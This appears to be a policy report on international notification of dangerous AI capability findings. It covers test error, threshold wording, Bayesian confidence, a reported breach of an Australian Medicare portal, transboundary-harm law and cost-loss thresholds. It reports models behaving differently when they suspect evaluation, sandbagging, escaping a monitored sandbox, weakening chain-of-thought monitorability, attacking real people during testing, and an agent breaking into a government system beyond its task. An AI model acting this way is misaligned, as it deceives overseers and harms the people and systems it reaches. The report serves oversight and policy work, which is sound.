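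Running many tests also makes false alarms more likely. If a harmless model has a 10% chance of triggering each of 20 independent tests, it has an 88% chance of triggering at least one. A notice that reports one alarming result and omits the other 19 is misleading, even if everything in it is true.

### Errors that hide danger

Testers miss abilities mostly because they stop too early. Some told Axios (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026) that developers now give them far less time with a model before its release. Small samples make this worse. If a model breaks into the hospital program one time in five, ten attempts will all fail about 11% of the time, and a hurried team might conclude that the model can't break in.

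The model may also behave differently because it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) presents evidence on this and related problems. In one test before release, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article about the findings. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the running notes a model makes as it works. Chow (2026) reported in June, in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of testing to nearly the level of American ones within a few months.

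The 96% figure measures how often the model raised the question of whether it was being tested, not how often the answer changed its behavior. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, notes that in 43% of transcripts from Anthropic's own audits of the same model, reviewers linked its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about which way the choices changed or by how much.

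A small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2, the version of the same model with stronger safeguards, a task in which it could take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when peralice added one line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it shows how a model could look well behaved in a test and behave worse afterwards.

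How much a model's awareness of being tested matters depends on what the testers want to know. The hospital test examined what the model can do, and recognising an exercise does not give a model the skill to break in. Awareness could distort such a result only if the model held back on purpose, which testers call sandbagging. A positive result is therefore fairly safe from this error, more so than a negative one. Results are much less reliable, whether positive or negative, when testers ask what a model would do if left alone, for example whether it would attack a hospital that nobody had mentioned.

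Testers can also dismiss a real warning sign because the model thought it was in a simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated this after AISI's own breach during testing in July, in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people. They recreated the test and found that the model often decided, for unsound reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

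Reading a model's reasoning used to be one of the better ways to catch both cheating and sandbagging, but it is becoming less reliable because models can now do more without writing anything down. When AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without letting it write out its working, the model solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Earlier models had managed only problems that take about six minutes. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical paper behind AISI's report, conclude that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

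### "We could not rule it out"

Many findings will be less definite than the one in the hospital case. A developer often argues that a model is safe by showing that it fails at easy versions of a dangerous task. When a new model passes the easy versions, the developer can no longer make that argument, but passing them does not show that the model can do the dangerous task itself. Anthropic was in this position in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger security and safeguards because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the company's threshold for help with chemical and biological weapons.

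Later judgements have had the same form. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published in September, placed the model below the company's higher threshold for such weapons, though "with some uncertainty". In November METR (2026) wrote that it was "uncertain" but thought it "unlikely" that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development.

Phrases like these could mean a 1% chance or a 40% chance, and a foreign official cannot tell which. Such a notice is useful only if the sender also states what test would have settled the question, whether anyone ran it, and a rough probability.

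Officials should also avoid treating a company's precautions as proof that its model is dangerous. According to Apollo Research (2026), the EU's Code of Practice asks developers to include safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. A careful company will therefore sometimes act as though a model has reached a threshold when it probably has not. If other governments count every such decision as a confirmed danger, companies will have a reason to leave out the margin.

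### Why two states can disagree about a threshold

Two governments with identical test results can still disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, because thresholds are mostly defined in words. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve companies against 65 criteria borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept, and many thresholds relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable definitions.

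The scores are low partly because the standard is demanding for a young industry, and the researchers graded what companies had written, not what they do. The vagueness still matters for a treaty. Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, so whether a finding counts can depend on what another company recently released.

Anthropic's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are more specific than most. A model reaches the lower threshold, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it could replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Neither definition specifies a score, a number of attempts or a control group, so another evaluator could reach a different conclusion from the same evidence.

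The wording also changes. CB-2 used to focus on whether a model could assist moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The focus is now on whether it could replace world-leading specialists from start to finish, according to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record kept by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. Anthropic described the change as a clarification. But a government that had copied the old wording into its own rules could say that a model had crossed the line if it substantially helped a funded team of biologists without replacing their best people, and a government that followed the new wording could disagree.

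Anthropic had already reworded its threshold for AI research in April, and again considered the substance largely unchanged. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, has sections on updates to both thresholds. A notice saying "the model has reached CB-2" is therefore unclear unless it includes the text and date of the definition.

Numerical thresholds would reduce these disagreements but not end them. If a treaty set a threshold at a 24-hour time horizon, GPT-5.6 Sol would be under it, over it or far over it, depending on how METR scored the model's cheating. In another example, from AISI's monitoring research, AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, but when it tried, it escaped without setting off an alarm 45% of the time, against less than 15% for earlier models. Its success rate across all runs was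 therefore about 16%, so a treaty with a 20% limit would need to specify which rate counts.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) notes that nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed a developer's threshold. It also warns that arguments over where a threshold lies can block joint action, as has happened in climate negotiations. States that want a short list of reportable findings would do better to describe a test than a level of danger. An entry might read: "the model finds and uses an unknown flaw in a program from an agreed set, without human help, in at least two of 20 attempts, within an agreed budget". Two governments that applied this entry to the same test log could expect to reach the same conclusion.

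### A checklist for a finding

An official who receives a laboratory finding, or has to decide whether to send one, can test its strength with five questions.

1. **Has anyone repeated it?** The finding should include the number of attempts and successes, and somebody should have read the logs for shortcuts. One successful break-in shows that the model can do it, provided that the route was genuine. It does not show how often.
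2. **Has anyone independent repeated it?** Independence means different people using different tasks and tools, not simply a different letterhead. METR's preliminary assessment of Mythos 5.1 rested mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview. METR also ran a few tests of its own during 10 business days of access, as METR (2026) explains, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR signed off on it. AISI could not fill the gap, because Anthropic reportedly gave it no access to that model before release, for the first time, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.
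3. **Did the testers make a full effort?** They should state the budget, the tools and the version of the model, and whether results were still improving when they stopped. This question matters most when the result is negative.
4. **Did they run it with and without safeguards?** The result without safeguards shows what a thief would get. The result with them shows what an ordinary customer would get. A notice that gives only one of the two will mislead somebody, and a single figure with no label is worse.
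5. **What do existing tools already allow?** The biology trial could answer this because half its participants had only the internet. For the hospital model, the testers could give the same task to older public models and to a competent human with ordinary hacking software. If those succeed too, hospitals have a problem, but the new model is not the cause of it.

The hospital finding, in its original form, would rate as weak, though it might still be true. The testers had only one success, by their own team, on a machine with no defenders, and they had made no comparison with other tools.

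### What a positive result is worth

Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability given new evidence, shows roughly how far each step should move an official's opinion. In this example, which uses invented numbers, a model is dangerous if a criminal with little skill could use it to break into a working hospital. Suppose that 5% of new models of this kind are dangerous, and that the hospital test flags 80% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones.

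The probability that a flagged model is dangerous is the share of all models that are dangerous and flagged, divided by the share that are flagged for any reason:

(0.05 × 0.80) ÷ (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.10) = 0.04 ÷ 0.135 ≈ 0.30

Many people expect an answer near 80%. It is only about 30% because harmless models are so much more common that their occasional false alarms outnumber the true ones. Now a second team, whose mistakes have nothing to do with the first team's, runs a test with the same error rates, and it is positive too. The starting point is now 0.296 (30% before rounding):

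(0.296 × 0.80) ÷ (0.296 × 0.80 + 0.704 × 0.10) ≈ 0.77

The table follows 10,000 imaginary models through the same steps. In the last row, the first team repeats its own test, and there is no second team.

| Stage | Dangerous models | Harmless models | Share that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Flagged once | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| Flagged again by an independent team | 320 | 95 | 77% |
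| Flagged again by the same team | 380 | 665 | 36% |

A repeat by the same team adds so little because it repeats the team's mistakes. If the testers left a password on the machine, it will be there the second time, and the harmless model that found it will probably find it again. METR noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a team that reuses its prompts may get the same false result. The last row assumes that, of the models that passed once, 70% of the harmless ones and 95% of the dangerous ones would pass again. If both figures were 100%, the repeat would add nothing and the probability would stay at 30%. Repeating a test is still worthwhile because it catches errors that come from chance, such as one lucky run.

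Two outside teams can also make the same mistake. If both test the model on a network without defenders, a second success still does not show whether the model could succeed against defenders. A second test is most useful when it changes the part of the first test that an official doubts.

The same rule applies to negative results. If the first test does not flag a model, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 5% to about 1.2%. But if half of the dangerous models that would have triggered the test recognise it and deliberately underperform, the test catches only 40% of the dangerous ones, and a clean result leaves the chance at about 3.4%. An easy test, of the kind that leads to "we could not rule it out", is better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. If 95% of dangerous models and half of the harmless ones pass such a test, failing it lowers the chance of danger from 5% to about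 0.5%, while passing it raises the chance only to about 9%.

Nobody knows the true error rates of today's tests, because measuring them would require many models already known to be dangerous or harmless. The starting estimate is also a matter of judgement, and governments will differ on it. A state that has watched the developer's last three models closely might start at 20%, and another state at 5%. One positive result would raise their estimates to 67% and 30%, and a second independent positive would raise them to 94% and 77%. How sure a state needs to be before it sends a notice depends on how much harm a mistaken notice would do, but two governments that share their test results can at least expect their estimates to move closer together.

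## Choosing when to notify: first signal, confirmation or deployment decision

In the example above, one alarming test put the chance that the hospital model is dangerous at about 30%, and a second test by an independent team raised it to 77%. If country A warns others after the first test, the warning may well be wrong. Officials in country B would rather act on the higher figure, but their hospitals stay exposed while the second team works, and by then a warning may be too late to help.

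### Three dates that an outsider can check

Many reporting deadlines run from the moment a company becomes "aware" of a danger, so an outsider has to prove what the company's staff knew. A deadline that runs from a dated record is easier to enforce.

The test log records the first signal. Testing software writes down when each run took place and what the model did. If states have described in advance what counts as a reportable result, the first signal dates from the first run that fits the description, even if nobody had read the log by then. An inspector can find the date by comparing the log with the description. States have to write the description beforehand because almost any long log contains something that looks alarming in hindsight.

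A named person at the developer records internal confirmation by signing a document that accepts the result after a repeat test and a review. A developer could delay by leaving the document unsigned, so the rule also needs a time limit. After 28 days, for example, the developer would have to accept the finding, reject it in writing with reasons, or explain what is still missing.

The deployment decision is recorded in the minutes of the meeting where the developer decided to release, restrict or withhold the model. Outsiders rarely see these, and the public announcement can come much later. The developer's access records are a better guide, since they show when anyone outside the testing team could first use the model. Staff at Anthropic, for example, were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it.

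| Moment | Record | Who controls the date | Chance of danger in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First signal | Time on the test log | Nobody, once the test has run | 30% |
| Internal confirmation | Signed acceptance of the result | The developer, up to a limit | 36% if the same team repeats the test, 77% if an independent team does |
| Deployment decision | Minutes, or first access outside the testing team | The developer | No change unless somebody tests again |

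### Arguments for each moment

A notice at the first signal gives other countries the most time, and the developer can't postpone it once the test has run. But if a model that triggers a notice has a 30% chance of being dangerous, seven out of ten notices would concern harmless models. A harmless model is likely to set off at least one alarm if it goes through enough tests, so nearly every new model could lead to a notice. Early reports can also get the details wrong, as they did with the H5N1 experiments.

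By the time a developer has confirmed a result internally, it has corrected some of the mistakes in the first signal and can answer a worried health ministry's questions. American drug rules start the reporting deadline at a similar point. But the developer decides when it has checked enough, and it has good commercial reasons to check again. A repeat by the same team also adds little evidence, so waiting for the developer's own confirmation may delay the notice without making it much more reliable. An independent repeat is worth more, but the developer has to give someone else access to the model.

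When a developer decides to deploy a model, it knows which safeguards the model will have and who will get access. A notice at this point also reveals less, because the company is about to announce the model anyway. Governments that want to protect their companies' secrets would probably prefer this timing, and some rules already use it. The European Union's Code of Practice, for example, asks for the model report when a model goes on the market.

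### Why the deployment decision can be too late

An AI model can be dangerous before it is released. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes several ways an unreleased model could cause a catastrophe. A thief could steal the weights of a model that only staff are using, the developers could misuse it, or a sufficiently capable model could copy itself out of the company's computers before training has finished. The paper imagines an AI project run by the American government, but a private laboratory faces the same risks.

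Other developers may be close to the same ability. Suppose the hospital model's developer confirms the finding on 1 March, works on safeguards and releases the model on 1 July, but a less careful rival releases an equally capable model on 1 June. A notice tied to the first company's release would reach country B a month after its hospitals became exposed. The worry is realistic, since OpenAI released a security model in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos.

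Some models never reach a deployment decision. A company can use a model internally for months or abandon it without a formal decision, so a rule that required notice only after a deployment decision would not cover these models. The case below involved such a model.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI model broke into a website that the Australian government uses to publish statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The breach happened during testing, but it was also a real-world event because the model affected a system outside the test that nobody had offered for testing.

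OpenAI was training and evaluating an experimental model that it did not intend to release, without the full safeguards of its public products. The model's task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. When it had trouble finding the figures, it got into the non-public part of the portal, where it ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own, according to the company's statement as reported in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the model had read any medical records.

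The dates come mainly from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out in Australian time:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the break-in |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 a.m. | The model gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 a.m. | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 83 |
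| 11 September, 2:12 p.m. | Agency staff start work on the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the security hole | 88 |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office hears of it | 92 |
| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announces it | 97 |

Albanese dated the break-in to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). This is consistent with the 19 June date, because early morning on the 19th in Canberra was still 18 June in California. For the same reason, OpenAI's record may date from 11 August in California. A treaty with deadlines in hours should specify Coordinated Universal Time, the world's standard clock, to avoid arguments about dates.

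How late OpenAI was depends on when the clock starts. Suppose a rule gave it 72 hours:

- If the clock started with the break-in, the notice was due on 22 June, seven weeks before OpenAI recorded the incident.
- If it started when OpenAI recorded the incident, the notice was due by 15 August, and the company missed the deadline by 26 days.
- If it started when OpenAI was satisfied that it understood the facts, the company could choose the date itself.
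- If it started with the decision to release the model, no notice was ever due.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. He said OpenAI had since learned that it is "better to inform even with partial information", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports.

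Waiting did not make the notice accurate either. In the September email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. By the end of the month, its public account listed credentials among what the model had retrieved. A provisional notice in mid-August might have contained the same mistake, but it would have given Australia four more weeks to close the hole and look for others.

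OpenAI found the break-in only because it went back over billions of old test and training runs after the Hugging Face attack in July. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the break-in without the email. If the deadline for notifying is counted from when a company learns of an event, companies that do not check their logs have an advantage. Counting from when the event is logged gives companies a reason to check, but a company that monitored its tests reasonably well could still miss the deadline. A compromise is to count from when the company finds the event and set a maximum time for checking the logs.

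There was a further delay after the notice arrived, because OpenAI had sent it to an address where members of the public report security problems, and staff took almost 36 hours to notice it. The agency passed it to the Australian Cyber Security Centre on 15 September (Coker, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, 2026). Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had told the government in an unacceptable way (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026). A notification deadline should therefore count as met only when a responsible official acknowledges the notice, because a sender could otherwise meet it by emailing the wrong inbox.

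Five days before the email, MLex's *OpenAI reworks framework to report AI-breakout cyberattacks* (2026) reported that OpenAI would soon publish a framework for reporting such attacks, after an earlier breakout had led to a hack of Wikipedia in Germany. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, OpenAI apologised and offered to help Australia work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. Australia is considering compulsory reporting, and both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome it.

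### The law on cross-border harm

States already have some general rules on when to warn a neighbour about a danger on their own territory. The fullest statement of these rules is the 19 articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, adopted in 2001. The articles cover lawful activities that risk causing significant harm in another country, such as running a chemical plant beside a shared river.

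The articles contain two separate duties to notify. The text in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) sets them out as follows:

- **A known risk (Articles 7 and 8).** Before a state authorises an activity, it must assess the possible harm to other countries. If the assessment indicates a risk of significant harm, the state must give "timely notification" to the countries likely to be affected and send them the available technical information. It must then wait up to six months for a reply before it decides.
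- **An emergency (Article 17).** The state must notify the countries likely to be affected "without delay and by the most expeditious means" available to it.

The first duty resembles notification at internal confirmation, since it comes after an assessment and before a decision. The second duty suits real-world events. The articles therefore support a slower track for laboratory findings and a faster one for incidents.

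The articles also count a low probability of disastrous harm as a risk. A 30% chance that a model can shut down hospitals would probably qualify, if the articles covered AI at all. According to an earlier United Nations text on the drafts, prevention includes notifying other states of risks recognised only after an activity has begun. This would fit the case of a developer that discovers a dangerous ability halfway through testing.

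The articles are not a treaty, and the General Assembly "took note" of them (Pemmaraju 2023, *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*). But the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states, has applied similar duties in two cases.

The first, Pulp Mills, was a dispute between Argentina and Uruguay over paper-pulp factories on the river that forms their border. A 1975 treaty required each country to inform a joint river commission of such plans. Uruguay gave the factories their initial environmental permits without doing so, and argued that there would not be enough information to judge the harm at such an early stage. *Article 12*, a commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention on shared rivers, explains that the ICJ rejected this argument in 2010. The ICJ's summary of the case records its finding that Uruguay broke the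 treaty by not informing the commission before it issued the permits.

According to the Court, Uruguay should first have given the commission enough information to form a preliminary view of whether there was a risk. It should then have sent Argentina a full environmental assessment, through the commission, before deciding whether the project was acceptable. An AI rule could copy this by requiring an early notice with incomplete information and a formal notice once an assessment exists. The Court also held that information from the companies building the mills could not replace notification by Uruguay. By analogy, if the United States had had a duty to notify, Anthropic's public announcement of Mythos would not have satisfied it.

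The Pulp Mills decision depended on a particular treaty, but in its 2015 judgment on disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua, the Court described what general international law requires of any state. Before starting an activity that could harm a neighbour's environment, a state must find out whether there is a risk of significant harm. If there is, it must carry out an environmental impact assessment. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state must notify and consult the neighbour where that is necessary to decide how to prevent or reduce the harm.

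Costa Rica built a road about 160 kilometres long beside a border river without first assessing the environmental impact. The Court found that Costa Rica had broken its duty to assess, but did not decide whether it should also have notified Nicaragua, because there was no assessment for such a notice to follow. The equivalent in AI would be a developer that never ran the test. If a duty to notify depends on an assessment, there also needs to be a separate duty to carry out that assessment.

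A government that wanted to rely on this law to demand notice of a laboratory finding would face several difficulties.

The articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences". If a chemical plant leaks, the poison flows downstream, but if a model helps somebody steal patient records, the harm travels through software and a criminal's choices. The Commission's commentary uses the example of a weapons stockpile. The articles cover the risk that it explodes by accident, but not the risk that somebody uses the weapons in war, because storing them does not mean that this will happen. The risk from a dangerous model on a company's servers is more like the risk of weapons being used in war. The Court's two cases also concerned rivers, and the Court spoke of harm to the environment.

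The articles also assume that a state authorises the activity. The American government does not license frontier models, so it makes no approval decision before which it could notify other states. The law still covers private companies' activities on a state's territory. But a wait of up to six months would be hard to apply to AI, because rivals may catch up in about that time.

Article 14 lets a state withhold information vital to its national security or to industrial secrets, although it must still cooperate in good faith and share as much information as it can. Governments would often use this exception for findings about hacking.

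Two other features of the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) would be worth copying into an AI agreement. Under Article 11, a country with reasonable grounds to suspect a risk can ask for a notification, and if the other country thinks it owes none, it must explain why in writing. This would help country B if it heard a rumour about the hospital model. Countries that receive a notice also have no veto over the activity, which makes it easier for a government to agree to send one.

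The Commission's reasoning in the same commentary also counts against the short list of reportable abilities proposed earlier. The Commission decided against listing dangerous activities because it thought any list would leave things out and soon become outdated as technology changed, and that risk depends mostly on how and where people carry out an activity. These are good reasons to revise an AI list often, but a general phrase such as "significant risk" would leave each government to decide whether its own companies' models qualified. The Commission accepted that states could agree on lists in their own treaties.

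### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Astronomers already issue asteroid warnings at a fixed probability of impact and end them when better evidence arrives. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered an asteroid, 2024 YR4, that was probably between 40 and 90 metres wide, large enough to destroy a city. Early calculations showed a small chance that it would hit the Earth on 22 December 2032.

The International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, has agreed to send out a warning when an object more than 10 metres wide has a chance of impact above 1%. On 29 January 2025, with the estimate at about 1.3%, it did so through the United Nations. NASA's estimates then moved quickly:

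| Date in 2025 | Chance of impact in 2032 |
|---|---|
| 29 January | 1.3% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

The 3.1% peak was the highest NASA had recorded for an object of this size or larger. Less than a week later the danger had almost disappeared, and the network ended its warning.

The estimate rose before it fell because each new observation shrank the region of space where the asteroid might be in 2032. That region was long and thin, and at first it included the Earth. As it shrank, the Earth took up a larger share of it, and the probability of impact went up. Then an observation shrank the region so far that the Earth was outside it, and the probability fell.

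The rising figure therefore did not mean the asteroid was likely to hit. If astronomers' estimates are sound, about 99 of every 100 warnings sent at 1% will be withdrawn. The network had accepted that when it chose the threshold, so nobody had to admit to a mistake in February. A system for AI could do the same by telling recipients in advance how often it expects early notices to be wrong.

The warning also helped to produce better evidence. The asteroid was moving away and would soon be too faint for most telescopes until 2028, so observatories had only a few months to measure its path. An early notice about an AI model could also lead to better evidence if it prompted another country's testing institute to ask for access before the developer released the model.

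The comparison has limits. Anybody with a good enough telescope could observe 2024 YR4, and several centres calculated its path independently, so no government could hide or exaggerate the threat, and reporting it gave away no secrets. The date of the possible impact was known and nearly eight years off, whereas nobody can say when a thief might steal a model. AI testers also lack the well-tested methods astronomers use to calculate probability, so an official who writes "30%" about the hospital model is making a judgement, and other experts could reasonably say 10% or 60%.

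### What a needless warning costs

A one percent chance of impact is a sensible threshold for an asteroid warning because a warning costs little and the impact could kill many thousands of people. Weather forecasters have a method for choosing such thresholds called the cost-loss rule, which the meteorologists J. C. Thompson and Glenn Brier described in the 1950s.

Suppose a fruit grower can protect an orchard from frost by lighting heaters, at a cost of $1,000 a night. A frost would otherwise destroy $10,000 worth of fruit. Lighting the heaters costs $1,000 whether or not the frost comes, and saves $10,000 if it does. If *p* is the probability of frost, the heaters are worth lighting when *p* × 10,000 is more than 1,000, which means when *p* is above 10%. In general, with a cost *C* and an avertable loss *L*, a person should act when

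*p* > *C* ÷ *L*

For a warning between states, *C* is the cost of a needless warning and *L* is the loss that a timely one would prevent. The rule assumes that a warning costs the same whether or not the danger is real.

In the hospital case, an early notice is confidential, and the sender can correct or withdraw it. Sending it takes some officials' time and leaks a little commercial information. Suppose the combined loss is 1 unit. If the model is dangerous, a timely notice would avert a loss of 20 units by letting country B list the affected hospitals, bring forward updates and watch for break-ins. The sender should therefore give early notice if the probability that the model is dangerous is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%.

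A formal notice has bigger consequences. Ministers might order hospitals to disconnect their records from the internet, doctors would postpone operations, and the developer might lose customers. Suppose a formal notice causes 12 units of harm and, if it comes in time, prevents 20 units beyond those the early notice has already prevented. Its threshold is 12 ÷ 20, or 60%.

The probabilities in the next table use the same invented error rates as the earlier example.

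| Evidence about the model | Chance that it is dangerous | Early notice (above 5%) | Formal notice (above 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test yet | 5% | Not quite | No |
| Passed only an easy test | 9% | Yes | No |
| One positive hospital test | 30% | Yes | No |
| The same team repeats it | 36% | Yes | No |
| An independent team repeats it | 77% | Already sent | Yes |

At 30%, an early notice saves 6 on average and costs 1, so it is well worth sending. A formal notice would save the same amount but cost 12. At 77%, a formal notice saves 15.4 on average, more than the 12 it costs. The second row suggests that even a finding of "we could not rule it out" can justify an early notice.

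The result changes if, by the time the independent team finishes, criminals have had longer to get hold of the model and country B has less time to disconnect anything. Suppose a formal notice would then avert a loss of only 15. The threshold rises to 12 ÷ 15, or 80%. The evidence is as strong as before, at 77%, but the notice is no longer worth sending, because it would avert a loss of about 11.6 on average and cost 12. If the avertable loss fell below 12, the notice would not be worth sending even with certainty.

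The example also puts a rough limit on how long a second test can take. If the avertable loss shrinks by 1 with each week of delay, it falls below the break-even point of about 15.6 after a little more than four weeks. An independent team that needs two months would confirm the finding too late for a formal notice to be worth its cost. Country A would do better to give the team more people, or to find cheaper steps for country B to take in the meantime.

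The same arithmetic can help a country decide when to withdraw a notice. Suppose country A sends an early notice when the chance that a model is dangerous is 30%, and an independent team then tests the model and finds nothing. The chance drops to about 9%, which is still above 5%, because the test misses one dangerous model in five. A second independent negative test lowers it to about 2%. One failed attempt to repeat the result is therefore a reason to update the notice, and a second is a reason to withdraw it.

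These figures for harm are invented, and nobody can measure the real harms precisely. But the rule needs only their ratio. An official has to judge whether a mistaken early notice would do less than a twentieth of the harm that a timely one would prevent, which doesn't require knowing exactly how much harm a hospital shutdown would do.

A harder problem is that the burdens and benefits of a notice fall on different countries. Country A gives up information about its industry, while the hospitals that benefit are in country B. If country A considered only its own interests, it might never send a notice. A treaty can change this because country A would receive warnings from others in return, but a state that leads in AI would usually send more than it received.

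False alarms also do more harm as they add up. Suppose that after several withdrawn notices, a third of the hospitals in country B stop reacting. The loss that a formal notice can avert drops from 20 to about 13.3, and its threshold rises to 90%. The threshold for an early notice would rise only from 5% to 7.5%.

The rule works badly for the most extreme dangers. If a model could help somebody start a pandemic, the loss that a warning could prevent might be 1,000 times the cost of a formal notice, so the threshold for notifying would be a 0.1% probability. No test can tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance. For such capabilities, states would do better to agree on specific test results that always lead to a notice than to estimate probabilities each time.

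### A reporting threshold below the danger threshold

The early part of the timetable has no use if notices go out only when a model has clearly become dangerous. Hastings-Woodhouse argues that the threshold for reporting an ability should be well below the level at which the risk becomes unacceptable. The proposal covers reports from technical staff to leaders within a single national project, but the reasoning also applies between states, because a model can improve while officials are making decisions.

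*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-level framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published in July 2025. Its "yellow lines" are early warning indicators, and its "red lines" mark unacceptable risk. The framework calls for more protection and oversight when a model approaches a yellow line, and the developer may have to stop development or release if the model crosses a red line. States could use the yellow lines as triggers for an early notice.

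Under the list entry suggested earlier, a model reaches the danger threshold if it finds and uses an unknown flaw in at least two of 20 attempts. The reporting threshold could be one success in 20. A model with a true success rate of 10% would reach the danger threshold in only 61% of such tests, because luck plays a large part in 20 attempts, but it would reach the reporting threshold in 88%. A weaker model with a 1% success rate would reach the reporting threshold in 18% of tests and the danger threshold in about 2%. An early notice about the weaker model would usually lead to no further action, so the lower threshold makes sense only if early notices place little burden on the states involved.

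A notification rule based on test results works only if developers run the tests, so the rule should also set when they test. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes reports at regular intervals (such as every three months), each time the computing power behind a model grows by a set amount, and whenever a model shows a listed ability. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that companies have used different amounts of growth in computing power. In 2025 OpenAI's policy called for tests at every doubling of effective computing power (a measure that also counts better training methods), while Anthropic's used a factor of four and Google DeepMind's a factor of six.

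Notice can start before a test. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to estimate when they might build a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached. Zhang and colleagues point out that this lets the authorities prepare. Such a forecast would be too vague to trigger a warning, but a foreign testing institute could use it to decide when to have staff ready.

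### Deadlines for each stage

The timetable below combines these ideas. Its numbers are a starting point for negotiation, and the 28 days for an independent test come from the invented hospital figures.

| Stage | When the clock starts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Checking the logs | A test run ends | Developer checks for listed results and outside contact within 7 days |
| First signal | Developer finds a result above the reporting threshold | Developer tells its government within 72 hours |
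| Early notice | The government receives the report | Government notifies other states within 4 days |
| Independent test | Time of the first signal on the log | Result, or a written explanation of the delay, within 28 days |
| Formal notice | An independent team confirms the finding | Government notifies other states within 72 hours |
| Deployment decision | The developer decides to release, restrict or withhold the model | Update at least 14 days before any release, or within 14 days if there is none |
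| Withdrawal | Two independent tests find nothing, or somebody finds an error that explains the result | Within 72 hours |
| Real-world event, theft of a listed model, or loss of control over one | Somebody finds it | Developer or tester notifies its government and anyone affected within 24 hours, and the government passes it on at once |

A government would have to send an early notice within 14 days of the test run, using the information it has, even if it is still undecided. The deployment decision triggers an update, and it should trigger a first notice only if everyone missed the earlier signals. If officials and the developer disagree about whether a finding is confirmed, the early notice stays in force and the government reports the disagreement.

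Several of these limits have precedents, such as New York's 72 hours for incidents, the Code of Practice's two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and the roughly three days that health officials have for an urgent event. But most of them apply to harm that has already happened, so a government negotiating over laboratory findings should expect companies to ask for more time.

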